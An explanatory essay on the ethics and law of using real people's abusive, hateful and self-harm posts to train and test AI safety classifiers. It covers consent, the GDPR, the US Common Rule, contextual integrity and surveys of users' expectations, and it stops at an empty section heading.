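# Consent, privacy and the law when real abusive posts are used to train AI safety systems

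## What safety datasets contain and whose words they use

A safety dataset is a collection of harmful or sensitive text or images that developers use to train or test AI systems that must detect such material, refuse to produce it, or respond to it well. Much of the text comes from real people, including Wikipedia editors insulting each other, members of extremist networks on Twitter, and users of support forums who write that they want to die. They wrote for other readers, often years before today's chatbots existed, and researchers have seldom asked their permission.

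Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, cites a public catalogue that listed more than 110 datasets of hate speech and online abuse in 25 languages. Bhandari notes that researchers get such text from social media because it is cheap, accessible and easy to search.

### What the text is for

The oldest use of safety datasets is to train a safety classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or not. Developers show the model thousands of comments with people's judgements of them, and adjust it until its output matches those judgements. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, did this with 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten paid crowd-workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack. If seven out of ten thought it did, the model was trained to output 0.7 rather than a yes, which made it better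 at predicting the majority's judgement. The classifier did about as well as the pooled judgement of three workers, and the researchers then ran it on 63 million comments. Safety classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are called guard models.

Developers also use classifiers to filter the text used to train language models. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four such filters. One, which ships with the open training corpus Dolma, was trained on comments that Google's Jigsaw unit had published, including comments from Wikipedia. An angry remark on a Wikipedia page in 2010 can therefore affect which web pages are used to train a much later model. Another filter, HateBERT, was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open language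 model, describes scoring web documents in nine languages and discarding the worst 5% in each. Not every filter depends on recent posts. The Apertus classifiers were trained mainly on ToxicCommons, about 2 million passages that, according to *Common Corpus* (2025), come from public-domain heritage collections.

A third use is training chatbots to respond well. Developers usually pair a hostile or desperate message with a good answer and train the model to give similar answers. Abusive text can also serve as a negative example. *DExperts*, a method from 2021, uses two small language models, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the original pair. One was trained on Jigsaw comments with a toxicity score below 0.5, and the other on comments scoring 0.5 or higher. As a larger model generates text, the method makes words more probable if the first small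 model is likely to produce them and less probable if the second is. The second model in effect generates abuse in the style of real commenters, and its developers have put it online for download.

Testing an AI system on messages need not leave any trace of them in the system, but if researchers publish the messages, the writers' words are as exposed as they would be in a training set. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) assembled 10,003 messages that express distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts indirectly, and tested five AI systems on 2,001 of them. It compared the systems' answers with the preferences of six practitioners, as predicted by an automated stand-in for each. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra fully met the standard in 37.0% to 90.5% of cases, depending on which practitioner's stand-in set it.

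### One tweet, from posting to release

Members of Mittweida University of Applied Sciences collected more than 800,000 public posts and comments from the network around a German right-wing extremist group. One was a tweet from some time before the summer of 2016, which said that a certain building should be built, "preferably out of asbestos".

Nearly a decade later, Felser, Spranger and Siegel (2025) described what became of it in *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection*. GermEval is a series of competitions in which teams build systems for the same German-language task. The organisers drew a sample of 11,551 tweets. They replaced each mention of a user with a marker for the press, the police, a group or an individual, so that a model could still learn whom a tweet addressed. They then split the sample into batches of about 500 and gave each to four labellers.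 A majority judged that the asbestos tweet expressed a disturbingly positive attitude to violence. Felser and colleagues concede that this is hard to assess without knowing what kind of building the author meant. Across the whole set, agreement on the violence question was modest, at 0.376 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

The organisers published the data on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, in files that give each tweet's text and an ID but no other metadata. Eleven teams entered the competition. The best system scored 87% on violence, using a measure that gives the rare violent tweets as much weight as the harmless majority.

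A second round in 2026 added a task on criminal defamation. The organisers included a member of ZITiS, the German state's technical office for the security sector, according to the call in KONVENS's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials*. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* describes the winning entry, by Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026). They had 23,829 training tweets under a licence specific to the competition, and trained 469 models to find the best combination. They also showed GPT-5.4 five real tweets from each category, had it write 2,634 synthetic tweets for the rarest categories, and published them.

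If the person who wrote the asbestos tweet deleted it, the files on GitHub, the copies on the teams' machines and the models trained on them would not change. The masking also does not hide everyone the tweets attack, because it covers user mentions but not hashtags such as #Merkel.

### Where the text comes from

For years the standard material was a pair of datasets from Jigsaw. One holds comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors argue about articles. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists it at 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments. According to its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the dataset is under CC0, which waives all rights, but the comments themselves remain under Wikipedia's share-alike licence. The other dataset contains about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting system for news sites that shut down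 in 2017, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. Jigsaw is also closing Perspective, its scoring service and the best-known tool to come out of research on these comments. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the last day as 31 December 2026.

Twitter, now X, has been the other major source. Current datasets that draw on it include GermEval and *ALTO*. For *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,022 labelled items to improve the detection of gender-based abuse in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Some items were abusive messages that people had come across and forwarded to tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Messenger. The researchers found the others by searching X for keywords and saving the results with a browser script. They released the set under CC BY, which permits reuse with credit, and added conditions on its use.

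HateBERT was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. Gab and Parler attracted researchers because, according to Bhandari, their looser rules make them rich in hateful content. The best-known dataset in this group is HateXplain, released in 2021 with about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. It labels each post as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and records which community the post attacks (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026, *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*).

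Text about suicide and self-harm comes largely from forums. Tan and colleagues took most of theirs from Singaporean community sources and a smaller part from five public datasets, one of them made up of posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum. Before final exclusions, 3,975 of their messages were forum posts in their original wording, with identifying details removed. Language models rewrote the rest as chat messages, search queries or answers to an intake form. The researchers plan to release the messages under access conditions and withhold the source material. For the posts from public datasets, they assumed that the earlier publishers had already removed anything identifying. A post written in distress may therefore pass from one dataset to the next, with each team relying on the previous one to have protected the writer's identity.

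Chatbot logs are the newest source. LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) contains a million conversations between people and 25 models, collected through a public website. WildChat (2024) contains about as many with ChatGPT, from users who agreed to share their logs in return for free access. Unlike people posting on forums, these users were not writing for an audience.

### Whose words, and about whom

Most comments in abuse datasets are not abusive. To collect enough attacks, Wulczyn and colleagues took two thirds of their comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, choosing five comments around each block. Even among these comments, only 16.9% were attacks. Across the whole dataset the figure was 11.7%, so about 102,000 comments came from people who were not attacking anyone on that occasion. In the 2026 GermEval data, the harmless class makes up between 87% and 97% of every task.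 The argument that abusers have forfeited their claim to privacy would therefore apply to only a small share of the people whose comments are used, even if it were sound.

A person who writes an abusive post still has an interest in not being traced. Felser and colleagues hope that their work will help the police analyse social media during criminal investigations, and some of the tweets may themselves be offences. The person who wrote the post also has an interest in not being labelled violent because of a guess about a building.

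Authors in distress differ in that the sensitive facts are about themselves. They may have posted under a nickname so that no employer or parent would find out. To match each post with a fictional persona, Tan and colleagues had a language model estimate the real author's age, sex, education, marital status and occupation. Yet people in distress also stand to gain the most from systems trained on such posts. Practitioners told the researchers that young people now write "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for self-harm scars, and a chatbot that hasn't been trained on such phrases may not recognize that someone needs help.

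A harasser's consent to the use of an abusive post does not cover the person the post targets. Targets also differ in what they want. Zhang and colleagues labelled 87 Swahili items as doxxing, the publication of someone's address or other private details, and left such posts out of the public release to protect the survivors. But existing tools detect doxxing badly. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the larger of two OpenAI guard models missed 62% of the doxxing posts and a model trained on ALTO missed 31%, though these percentages are rough because the test included only 13 such posts. Removing a doxxing post makes the woman it describes safer, but training a classifier on it would make the next target safer.

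Whole groups also have a stake in how accurately the classifier works. Stranisci and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people, against 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students reviewed 500 sentences by hand and would have kept about nine in ten of those that the filters and guard models flagged. Two reviewers are weak evidence for an exact rate, but their disagreement with the filters and models is large. A filter built from abuse aimed at a group can end up treating the group's name as a sign of abuse.

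Safety datasets also include bystanders, who are easier to forget because they are mentioned in posts they did not write. The form that Wulczyn and colleagues gave their workers had a separate box for attacks that a comment only reports, with the example "Bob said Henri sucks". The writer of such a comment may be complaining about abuse, and the dataset includes both Bob and Henri though neither wrote the comment. Posts about self-harm are likely to mention mothers, former partners and therapists in the same way.

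Workers read and label all this material. Jigsaw used 5,000 crowd-workers for its Wikipedia comments, and *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, an early release from that project, includes demographic data about each of them. Recent projects have done more to protect these workers. Zhang and colleagues trained their annotators, all of them women, to recognise and limit trauma before the work began. Tan and colleagues warned their practitioners what they would see, let them skip cases or withdraw, offered a debriefing and paid them. The people who wrote the forum posts, whom Tan and colleagues did not try to identify or contact, had none of these choices.

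### Three things called consent

Those practitioners consented to take part in research. In this kind of consent, a researcher explains what a study involves, and a person who is free to refuse agrees to join and may later leave. The idea comes from medical ethics. Ethics committees oversee the consent process and can waive the requirement under some conditions.

Consent has a narrower meaning in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. It also recognises five other grounds for using personal data, so a project can be lawful without anyone's consent. An ethics committee may excuse researchers from asking participants for consent, but the researchers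 still need one of the GDPR's grounds.

Users accept a platform's terms when they open an account, usually without reading them. This contract typically licenses the company to display and reuse what they post. Someone who describes her self-harm on a forum has accepted its terms, but she has not joined a study or given the specific, informed agreement that the GDPR defines as consent. The target of a harassing post may not have an account, and so may not have accepted the terms either.

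The *Apertus* report uses the word "consent" even more loosely, as the heading of a section about robots.txt, a small file in which a website's operator tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. The developers removed material from every site that had opted out by January 2025, including copies that crawlers had saved years earlier. This removed about 8% of their English data and went further than most developers go. But only the site's operator can give or refuse this kind of consent, because the people who post there don't control the file. Where a site had no such file, the developers assumed they had permission.

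### A running example

Suppose a team wants to build a classifier that recognises both self-harm and harassment. It plans to collect 10,000 posts from a public self-harm forum, which anyone can read without logging in, and 10,000 posts that harass people by name. Workers will label the posts, and the team will train the classifier and then publish the dataset so that others can check and extend the work. This scale is ordinary, since VEILED-SH has about as many messages and *A novel German TikTok hate speech dataset* describes 10,586 comments directed against politicians, women and others.

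The two halves put different people at risk. Exposure would hurt the people who wrote the forum posts, but in the harassing posts the person at risk is the target, whose name is often what makes the post recognisable as harassment. Training and publishing are also separate decisions, since the team could build the classifier and keep the posts to itself. It has not yet decided what to mask, whom to ask or who may download the result.

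Some people think the team may use both sets without asking anyone, because the posts are already public and the classifier will protect others from harm. Others reply that a public post does not imply consent, least of all from a person in crisis or a target who posted nothing, and that the team must ask permission or find other material. A third group would allow the work without individual consent if an independent body first weighs its benefits against its risks and can impose conditions.

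## The case for using public posts without asking

Researchers who collect posts without permission often defend the practice in a short ethics statement. *Echoes of Discord* (2025), a study of how people who post hate on Reddit react when someone answers back, has a typical one. The researchers argue that Reddit is a public forum and that users consent when they sign up to let third parties, including academics, use their data. They masked identifying details, limited the dataset to non-commercial research and judged that the benefits would outweigh the remaining risk of someone identifying a user.

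The argument that users consented is the weakest part of this case, because accepting a website's terms is not the same as agreeing to join a study. A stronger version does not rely on consent. On this version, people who choose to speak in public have no claim to be asked before others read, count or analyse what they said, especially when the purpose is to protect someone.

### Speaking in public

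Fuchs (2018), in *Dear Mr. Neo-Nazi, Can You Please Give Me Your Informed Consent*, uses the British Psychological Society's test that researchers without consent should study only behaviour that people would expect strangers to observe. Fuchs applied it to 4,193 tweets from 20 April 2016, Hitler's birthday, with hashtags such as #HappyBirthdayHitler. People use such hashtags to get attention, so Fuchs analysed the tweets without asking for consent. Fuchs would require consent for private messages and closed groups.

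This test concerns the person who posts. Someone who threatens a woman by name on an open platform expects strangers to see the threat, but she had no say in whether it appeared there. The fact that the post is public is a good reason to reject the harasser's objection to being in a dataset, but not hers.

### The trouble with asking

To get permission for 10,000 self-harm posts and 10,000 harassing ones, the team in the example would have to trace thousands of people who use nicknames, some of whom will have closed their accounts. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of users who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, says that getting consent after the fact is often infeasible even for hundreds of people. *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset of posts about rumours on X, treats the posts as personal data but also describes getting consent as often infeasible, and relies instead on the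 public interest of the research.

The difficulty of getting consent is by itself a weak reason to go without it, since many things require permission even when it is hard to get. The argument works only if the research is worth doing and would not happen if consent were required.

Some researchers have managed to ask. Duderstadt, Vendrov and colleagues (2026), in *The Community Archive*, describe a dataset of 5.37 million posts from X, all donated by the people who wrote them. Donors request a copy of their posts from X, wait a few days, then upload it, and they can withdraw it later. But the archive contains only 244 accounts, and the most active fifth wrote 64% of the posts. Software development and artificial intelligence are among the most common topics. Duderstadt and colleagues do not claim that the archive represents discussion on X.

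A donated collection of harassment would probably be even more skewed, because people willing to hand over their threats are unlikely to be typical of those who send them. Critics can fairly reply that collecting posts without consent also skews samples, as when Wulczyn and colleagues concentrated on blocked Wikipedia users. But researchers can describe and correct for a skew they chose more easily than one caused by refusals, because nobody knows what the missing posts contained.

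Fuchs also argues that requiring consent would let abusers censor research about themselves. A researcher who asks a neo-Nazi for permission to quote a violent threat will probably be refused, and may become the next person he threatens. Fuchs was writing about quotation in critical scholarship, but the argument is at least as strong for a safety classifier. By refusing consent, a man who has sent hundreds of threats could withhold from the training data the phrases that his targets need a filter to catch.

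Protecting victims is the most persuasive argument for this view, but it applies to fewer people than it seems to, because most comments in abuse datasets are not attacks. A classifier also needs harmless comments to learn the difference, and the people who wrote those have no victims to protect. To justify using their comments without asking, the team has to rely on the argument that asking is difficult.

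### Patterns and people

Another argument is that training a classifier on people's posts is quite different from reading someone's old posts to learn about that person, as an employer might. A developer who trains a classifier on 20,000 posts wants to know which words and constructions tend to occur in threats, not who wrote them. Removing one post would usually change the result very little.

In *Using Twitter for Criminology Research*, a case study first published in draft in 2016, Williams and Burnap explain how they drew this line at the Social Data Science Lab, which they directed at Cardiff University. Their project, funded by a British research council and Google, examined hateful reactions on Twitter to the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in London. They trained classifiers to find hateful tweets and modelled how those tweets spread. They knew of surveys in which users were uneasy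 about researchers collecting posts without explicit consent. But they planned only quantitative analysis and aggregate charts that kept users anonymous, and they considered Twitter's terms of service sufficient for that.

Williams and Burnap did not think Twitter's terms were enough to justify quoting users without asking. Twitter required anyone who reproduced a tweet to include the user's screen name and to respect later deletions, which is impossible in print. Even without the name, a reader could find the user by searching for the text. Williams and Burnap therefore decided to quote individuals only with their consent, whether the tweet was abusive or mundane, and otherwise to describe the tweet's theme or tone. Asking everyone was impractical, partly because Twitter allowed private messages only between users who followed each other. Fuchs, by contrast, would quote a political tweet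 without asking, as long as he removed the username of an ordinary user.

Under the Cardiff reasoning, the team could train its classifier but not publish its dataset, because publishing 20,000 posts is quotation on a very large scale. Williams and Burnap's laboratory never shared its Twitter data outside the project team, and destroyed personal data it no longer needed for research. Removing names is a poor substitute for withholding and deleting data in this way. *SCRum-9* removes user mentions but lists each post by its ID, and acknowledges that anyone can easily use the ID to look up the author.

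The case study also complicates the claim that classifiers are only about patterns, because a finished classifier labels particular people's posts as hateful and possibly criminal. Williams and Burnap therefore hold researchers responsible for keeping false alarms low. They found that a classifier trained on one event is less accurate on the language used about another, and that it may need fresh examples. A team that had to ask permission would have to ask again each time it updated the tool.

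### The Common Rule

In the United States, this view has support from the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), the federal regulation on research with human subjects. Federal agencies first published it in 1991, and researchers have had to comply with the current version since January 2019. The rule requires an institutional review board, the US form of ethics committee, to approve such research and check that researchers obtain informed consent. Whether a board has to review a dataset of posts depends largely on a few definitions, which the US health department (HHS) sets out in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

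Suppose the team works at a university with federal funding. A board would reason roughly as follows.

1. **Does the team deal with the people directly?** A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by intervention or interaction, or about whom the researcher obtains or uses "identifiable private information". Copying old posts involves no interaction, so only the second route is left.
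2. **Is the information private?** It is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect no observation or recording, or if someone provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. A post that anyone can open seems to meet neither description.
3. **Is it identifiable?** It is if the researcher knows the person's identity or may "readily" ascertain it. If the information is not private, or not identifiable, there are no human subjects and the rule does not apply.
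4. **If it is both, is it publicly available?** Secondary research on identifiable private information is exempt if the information is publicly available. "Secondary" means that the information already existed for some other purpose.

The board can therefore doubt its answers to the second and third questions and still find that the project needs no full review. The exemption also covers information about children. *Differentiating “Public” and “Private” Internet Spaces in IRB Review* (2020), a post by the commercial review company Advarra, points out that the exemption contains no exception for sensitive, stigmatising or embarrassing material. The exemption also doesn't depend on who made the information public, so a harasser who posts a woman's diagnosis may bring the diagnosis within it.

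If no exemption applies, the board can still waive consent, but only if the research involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. If the data are identifiable, the research must also be impracticable without identifiers. The difficulty of asking thousands of people can therefore count towards a waiver, but the other conditions must also be met.

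Review boards differ over what counts as public. In advice that HHS published in 2013, a committee on research protections recommended treating anything people intentionally post online as public, unless the law or the site's policies indicate otherwise. If a site's terms forbid research use, the committee would regard the posts as private. It would count posts open to every account holder on a social network as public behaviour, whereas the University of Arizona's *Internet and Social Media Research* (2022) classes data behind a password or registration as private. Saint Joseph's University (2019) gives research using unrestricted blogs, feeds and chat rooms as a typical example of research without human subjects. The committee's advice is not official policy, according to HHS's *SACHRP Recommendations* page, but CITI Program, which trains review boards, still listed it as a reference in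 2026.

Researchers also confuse exempt research with research that has no human subjects. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) explains that research without human subjects needs no review, but that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt. They must send the review board enough information to confirm the exemption, and a researcher who starts without doing so puts the institution in breach of its obligations, even if the work would have qualified.

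None of this is an official finding that the work is ethical. A board that finds no human subjects has decided only that the project is outside its remit. *Ethics of Open Data* (2022) warns against treating review boards, whose scope is narrow, as the whole of research ethics. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) also raises the question of whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers use their private information to develop AI. It reports concern that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly unidentifiable data.

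The rule covers only research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so most companies fall outside it. A company that builds a guard model with its own money generally needs neither a board's approval nor an exemption. This may include the developers whose classifiers screen the most messages.

### Do the tools reach the people they are meant to protect?

Defenders of using public posts without asking usually assume that the research benefits society. Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, looked for that benefit in 48 detection systems described in 37 papers (38 by another count in the review) published between 2016 and 2020. Wong doesn't say how many systems were in use, but reports that most went no further than releasing their training data. Only two, both from the same research group, clearly contributed something to the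 communities that hate speech targets. The researchers rarely obtained ethics approval. The field's most cited paper had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar and two in Overton, a large database of policy documents.

This weakens the argument that the protection people will gain justifies using their posts without asking. Wong's method can miss commercial uses, however, because it relies on papers and public data pages, where a company may never mention that it trained a product on a published dataset.

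Deployed systems such as Jigsaw's Perspective and the Dolma filter depend on this kind of text. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) describes the popular training sets for toxicity detection as either social media comments or synthetic text. Wong notes that large platforms remove harmful content with classifiers built in-house. But a platform can train these classifiers on posts it already hosts, so its need for real examples does not show that an outside team must scrape and publish them.

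It is also unclear how much the tools would improve with more posts. Suvarna and colleagues tested existing systems, including OpenAI's moderation tool, against the judgements of people from the groups that the posts were about. The systems matched those judgements 63.6% of the time on average. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so a tool that flagged nothing would have scored about 60%. The posts were machine-written, so the result is a poor guide to performance on a real platform. Still, a model trained on labels from members of those groups beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5%, so some of the errors seem to depend on who labels the posts. A team that justifies its dataset by the benefits of a classifier should be able to name someone who will use that classifier.

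### The self-harm forum

The argument that abusers should not be able to veto the use of their posts does not apply to the self-harm posts, which make up half of the team's dataset. Someone who writes about self-harm on a forum is one of the people the classifier is supposed to help. Her refusal might deprive others of a better tool, but she has done nothing to weaken her claim to refuse, and a researcher who contacts her does not risk becoming a target of abuse.

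The argument from public speech is weaker here too. Anyone can read the forum without logging in, so the Common Rule's exemption probably covers it. But a person describing her injuries to others with the same problem is not seeking attention the way someone using #HappyBirthdayHitler is. HHS's advisory committee drew a similar distinction in 2013 when it compared some online groups to Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, whose members expect confidentiality, and urged researchers to respect such expectations. It also suggested that boards consider reviewing sensitive research even when the regulation exempts it.

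Asking every author is as hard on the forum as elsewhere, and some will have died, so a rule that protects only living individuals would not cover them. The likely bias in a consenting sample is at least as serious as elsewhere, since people in the deepest crisis may be the least able to answer a request. But forums often have moderators, and guidelines that Fuchs helped to write suggest approaching a group's gatekeeper for approval and advice. A moderator cannot consent for the members, but can tell the team whether members would object.

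The claim that training concerns patterns applies equally to both halves, as long as the team keeps the posts to itself. But researchers who have used health posts without consent have not relied on that claim alone. For *Understanding who uses Reddit*, researchers did not ask the users with bipolar disorder for consent, but they got approval from an ethics committee at Lancaster University and treated protecting users' anonymity as a condition of going without consent.

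## The case that posting in public is not consent

People who object to collecting posts without permission argue that letting strangers read a post does not mean agreeing to every later use of it. A woman who describes her self-harm on an open forum knows that other visitors may read it, but she has not agreed to let paid workers label it or to let anyone download it in a file with thousands of other posts.

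Some researchers who collect posts now accept that posting in public is not consent. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) searched 5.7 million Reddit posts for accounts of harm from AI. They accept in their ethics statement that public availability and permissive licensing do not amount to consent. They did not ask the users for consent, but they released only summaries of the 575,000 posts they found, so that nobody could search for the original wording. They justify going ahead by citing a consensus among review boards that such data need no review, but this does not settle whether the users have grounds for complaint.

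### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, who works on information science at Cornell Tech, gives the best-known account of what that complaint might be. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that monitoring people in public can violate their privacy, which theories that equate privacy with secrecy have trouble explaining. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out the full theory, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as medicine or friendship.

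To describe a flow of information, Nissenbaum specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as confidentiality or a legal duty to disclose. Changing any one of the five can breach a norm even if the information stays the same. Defenders of street cameras, for instance, point out that any passer-by can see the people being filmed. Nissenbaum replies that people can see a passer-by looking at them but not who is watching through a camera.

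Someone who posts on a suicide-support forum tells other members about her suicidal thoughts in the hope of getting help, and she can usually delete the post later. If a team publishes the post in a dataset, the team becomes the sender, the recipients become labellers, developers and anyone who downloads the file, and a licence sets the terms. She can no longer withdraw what she wrote. Nissenbaum would call this a breach on its face, even though anyone could already read the post. Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned tweets for signs of distress, and the helpline Crisis Text Line both met objections of this kind.

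Nissenbaum accepts that such a breach can be justified, because some new flows do a great deal of good. She presumes in favour of the established norm, then compares how well the old and new flows serve the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, protects other people's health as well as the patient's, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. A support forum could suffer in the same way if members learned that researchers were copying their posts and began to write less frankly.

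But the purposes of the setting can also count in the team's favour. Nissenbaum allows that doctors may have to pass information to public health officials against a patient's wishes, because containing disease is one of medicine's purposes. Forum members want people in crisis to get help, and a good classifier might help with that. The team would still have to show that it needs these posts, and that it needs to publish them as well as train on them.

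The five factors in Nissenbaum's theory do not include what the recipient does with the information. The same file of self-harm posts could train a chatbot to respond with care or help an insurer spot risky applicants. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum to formalise the theory, has urged her to add use as a sixth factor, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Without that factor, the theory cannot easily give a safety purpose its proper weight.

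### "But the data is already public"

In September 2008, researchers from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released data from the Facebook profiles of an entire first-year class of 1,640 students at an unnamed American college. Facebook and the college had given permission, and Harvard's ethics committee had approved the project, but nobody had asked the students. The researchers removed names and required anyone who wanted the data to sign terms of use.

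Michael Zimmer, a privacy scholar then at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, worked out within days that the college was Harvard, without needing the dataset itself. The public guide to the dataset listed degree subjects that only Harvard offered, and the lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, had described Harvard's unusual housing system in a recorded talk. The guide also showed that some home states and nationalities had only one student, so anyone who recognised such a student could have learned their political views or sexual interests. Zimmer did not try to identify anyone. The researchers took the dataset offline, and it was still unavailable a year later.

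Kaufman defended the project by asking whether someone taking notes in a public square would need the consent of everyone there. Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, rejects the comparison. An observer in a square sees whoever is present, misses most of what goes on, and can record only what is visible. The Facebook researchers worked from a list of names, returned every year, and recorded politics, friendships and tastes. Some profiles were also not public. The research assistants belonged to Harvard's Facebook network, so they could probably open profiles that students had closed to outsiders.

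Although the point about closed profiles does not apply to a forum that anyone can read without logging in, the point about scale does, because scraping software can copy years of posts that no visitor would read through.

Zimmer and Kaufman disagree more fundamentally about what privacy protects. Kaufman had asked what a hacker would want with the data, which assumes that a privacy violation requires some harm. Zimmer appeals to dignity, arguing that taking someone's information out of its intended sphere and putting it in a database is an affront even if nothing bad follows. On this point he disagrees with people who say that training a classifier concerns patterns rather than persons. A team that trains its model and then locks the posts away has done little wrong if privacy is only protection from harm, but it has still wronged the writers if privacy includes control over where their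 words go.

The appeal to dignity is harder to defend on its own, since much ordinary history and literary scholarship also takes people's words out of their intended sphere. Zimmer's argument is strongest on publishing the data, where both ideas of privacy agree. He also doubts that Harvard's committee understood the risks. According to Kaufman, Harvard was comfortable with the project because the researchers did not talk to students.

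### What users expect

Nissenbaum's argument depends on the norms of a setting, and surveys can show part of what people there expect. A July 2016 survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, covered 268 people whose main Twitter account was public, nearly all of them in the United States. Of the respondents, 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. Yet most seem to have minded not being asked more than they minded the research. Only 14% said they would refuse if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, while 53% said they would agree and the rest said it would depend.

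The survey also asked how people would feel about the use of one of their tweets under various conditions.

| Condition | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| A computer program analyses it and no researcher reads it | 17% |
| It is one of millions of tweets | 21% |
| A paper quotes it anonymously | 26% |
| Researchers read it | 37% |
| It is one of a few dozen tweets | 47% |
| A paper quotes it with the username | 56% |
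| The user had since deleted it | 64% |
| Nobody informs the user at all | 67% |

These answers give some support to the view that training on posts is less intrusive than quoting them. But a safety dataset usually combines conditions from both ends of the table. A program analyses the posts, but workers read them first, nobody tells the writers, and some writers may have deleted them. The survey varied one condition at a time, so it cannot show how people would feel about the combination. Fifty-seven percent of respondents also said the study's subject would affect their view, and in written comments people were most protective of personal or embarrassing tweets.

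Users' concern also depends on the purpose of the research. Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017), in *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research*, surveyed 564 Twitter users in the UK, of whom roughly 350 to 370 answered the main questions. About 84% had little or no concern about university researchers using their posts, but about half were quite or very concerned about government and commercial research. This is a difficulty for safety datasets, because companies build many of the classifiers, and companies and police forces can also use the datasets that universities publish.

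About three quarters of these users knew that by accepting Twitter's terms they had agreed to let third parties have some of their information. But most of them evidently did not see this as permission to publish their posts, since four in five expected researchers to ask first and nine in ten expected anonymity.

Some of the groups that abusive posts often target were also more worried. The odds of expressing greater concern about government research were about twice as high for lesbian, gay and bisexual users as for heterosexual users. The odds of wanting anonymity were almost four times as high for ethnic minority users as for white users, but that figure is very uncertain because fewer than 40 ethnic minority users took part.

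Neither sample was random, and both surveys are about a decade old. Neither survey covered AI training or support forums, where users probably expect more privacy than on Twitter. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many users expect researchers to ask before publishing their words, but much weaker evidence of what users expect when developers train a classifier on posts they never release.

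Like Williams and Burnap, Williams and colleagues distinguish between analysing tweets and quoting them, and they spell out what consent to quotation requires. For sensitive content or vulnerable users, who in their view include people with an illness, they would not treat silence as consent, and the user would have to agree explicitly. They would not publish posts from accounts that had been inactive for several months. Under these rules, the team in the running example could publish only those self-harm posts whose writers had agreed.

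### What professional guidance asks

Both sides can appeal to the British Psychological Society's test of whether people would expect strangers to observe them. Fuchs used it to justify analysing neo-Nazi hashtags without consent. Williams and colleagues reply that most Twitter users do not see the platform as a place where strangers will observe them. People online write for an imagined audience, perhaps friends or others with the same illness, and disclose more than they would in a street. The test is sound if researchers find out what people expect, rather than inferring it from the fact that a page loads without a password.

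The Association of Internet Researchers, or AoIR, issued its first ethics guidelines in 2002. The 2019 edition, *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0*, was still the most recent one it named when it announced a roundtable on the subject for August 2026. AoIR's approach is to have researchers judge each case in its own setting instead of applying a fixed rule. An earlier edition, which Williams and colleagues quote, says that any judgement about privacy must consider the "expectations and consensus" of users. AoIR's guidelines also acknowledge how difficult consent can be to obtain, and urge researchers to reduce harm when they frame their questions, process sensitive data, and store or publish the results, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*

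European Commission guidance, as quoted in the University of Groningen's *Use of Social Media Data in Research Projects*, says researchers should consider whether users could be harmed "if their data are exposed to a new audience". It lists posts about mental health and suicidal feelings as sensitive. The University of Essex's *Research data and social media* has a section headed "The internet isn't a public place" and tells researchers to treat the deletion of a post as withdrawal of consent. Williams and colleagues report that the market research body ESOMAR asks researchers to make reasonable efforts to get permission to quote a post, or else to disguise the wording.

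Utrecht University's *Social media research* makes the most practical suggestion, which is to run a small pilot and ask users, or people who represent them, how private they think a space is. The team could easily do this with twenty forum members, even though it could not write to thousands.

### The Zurich experiment

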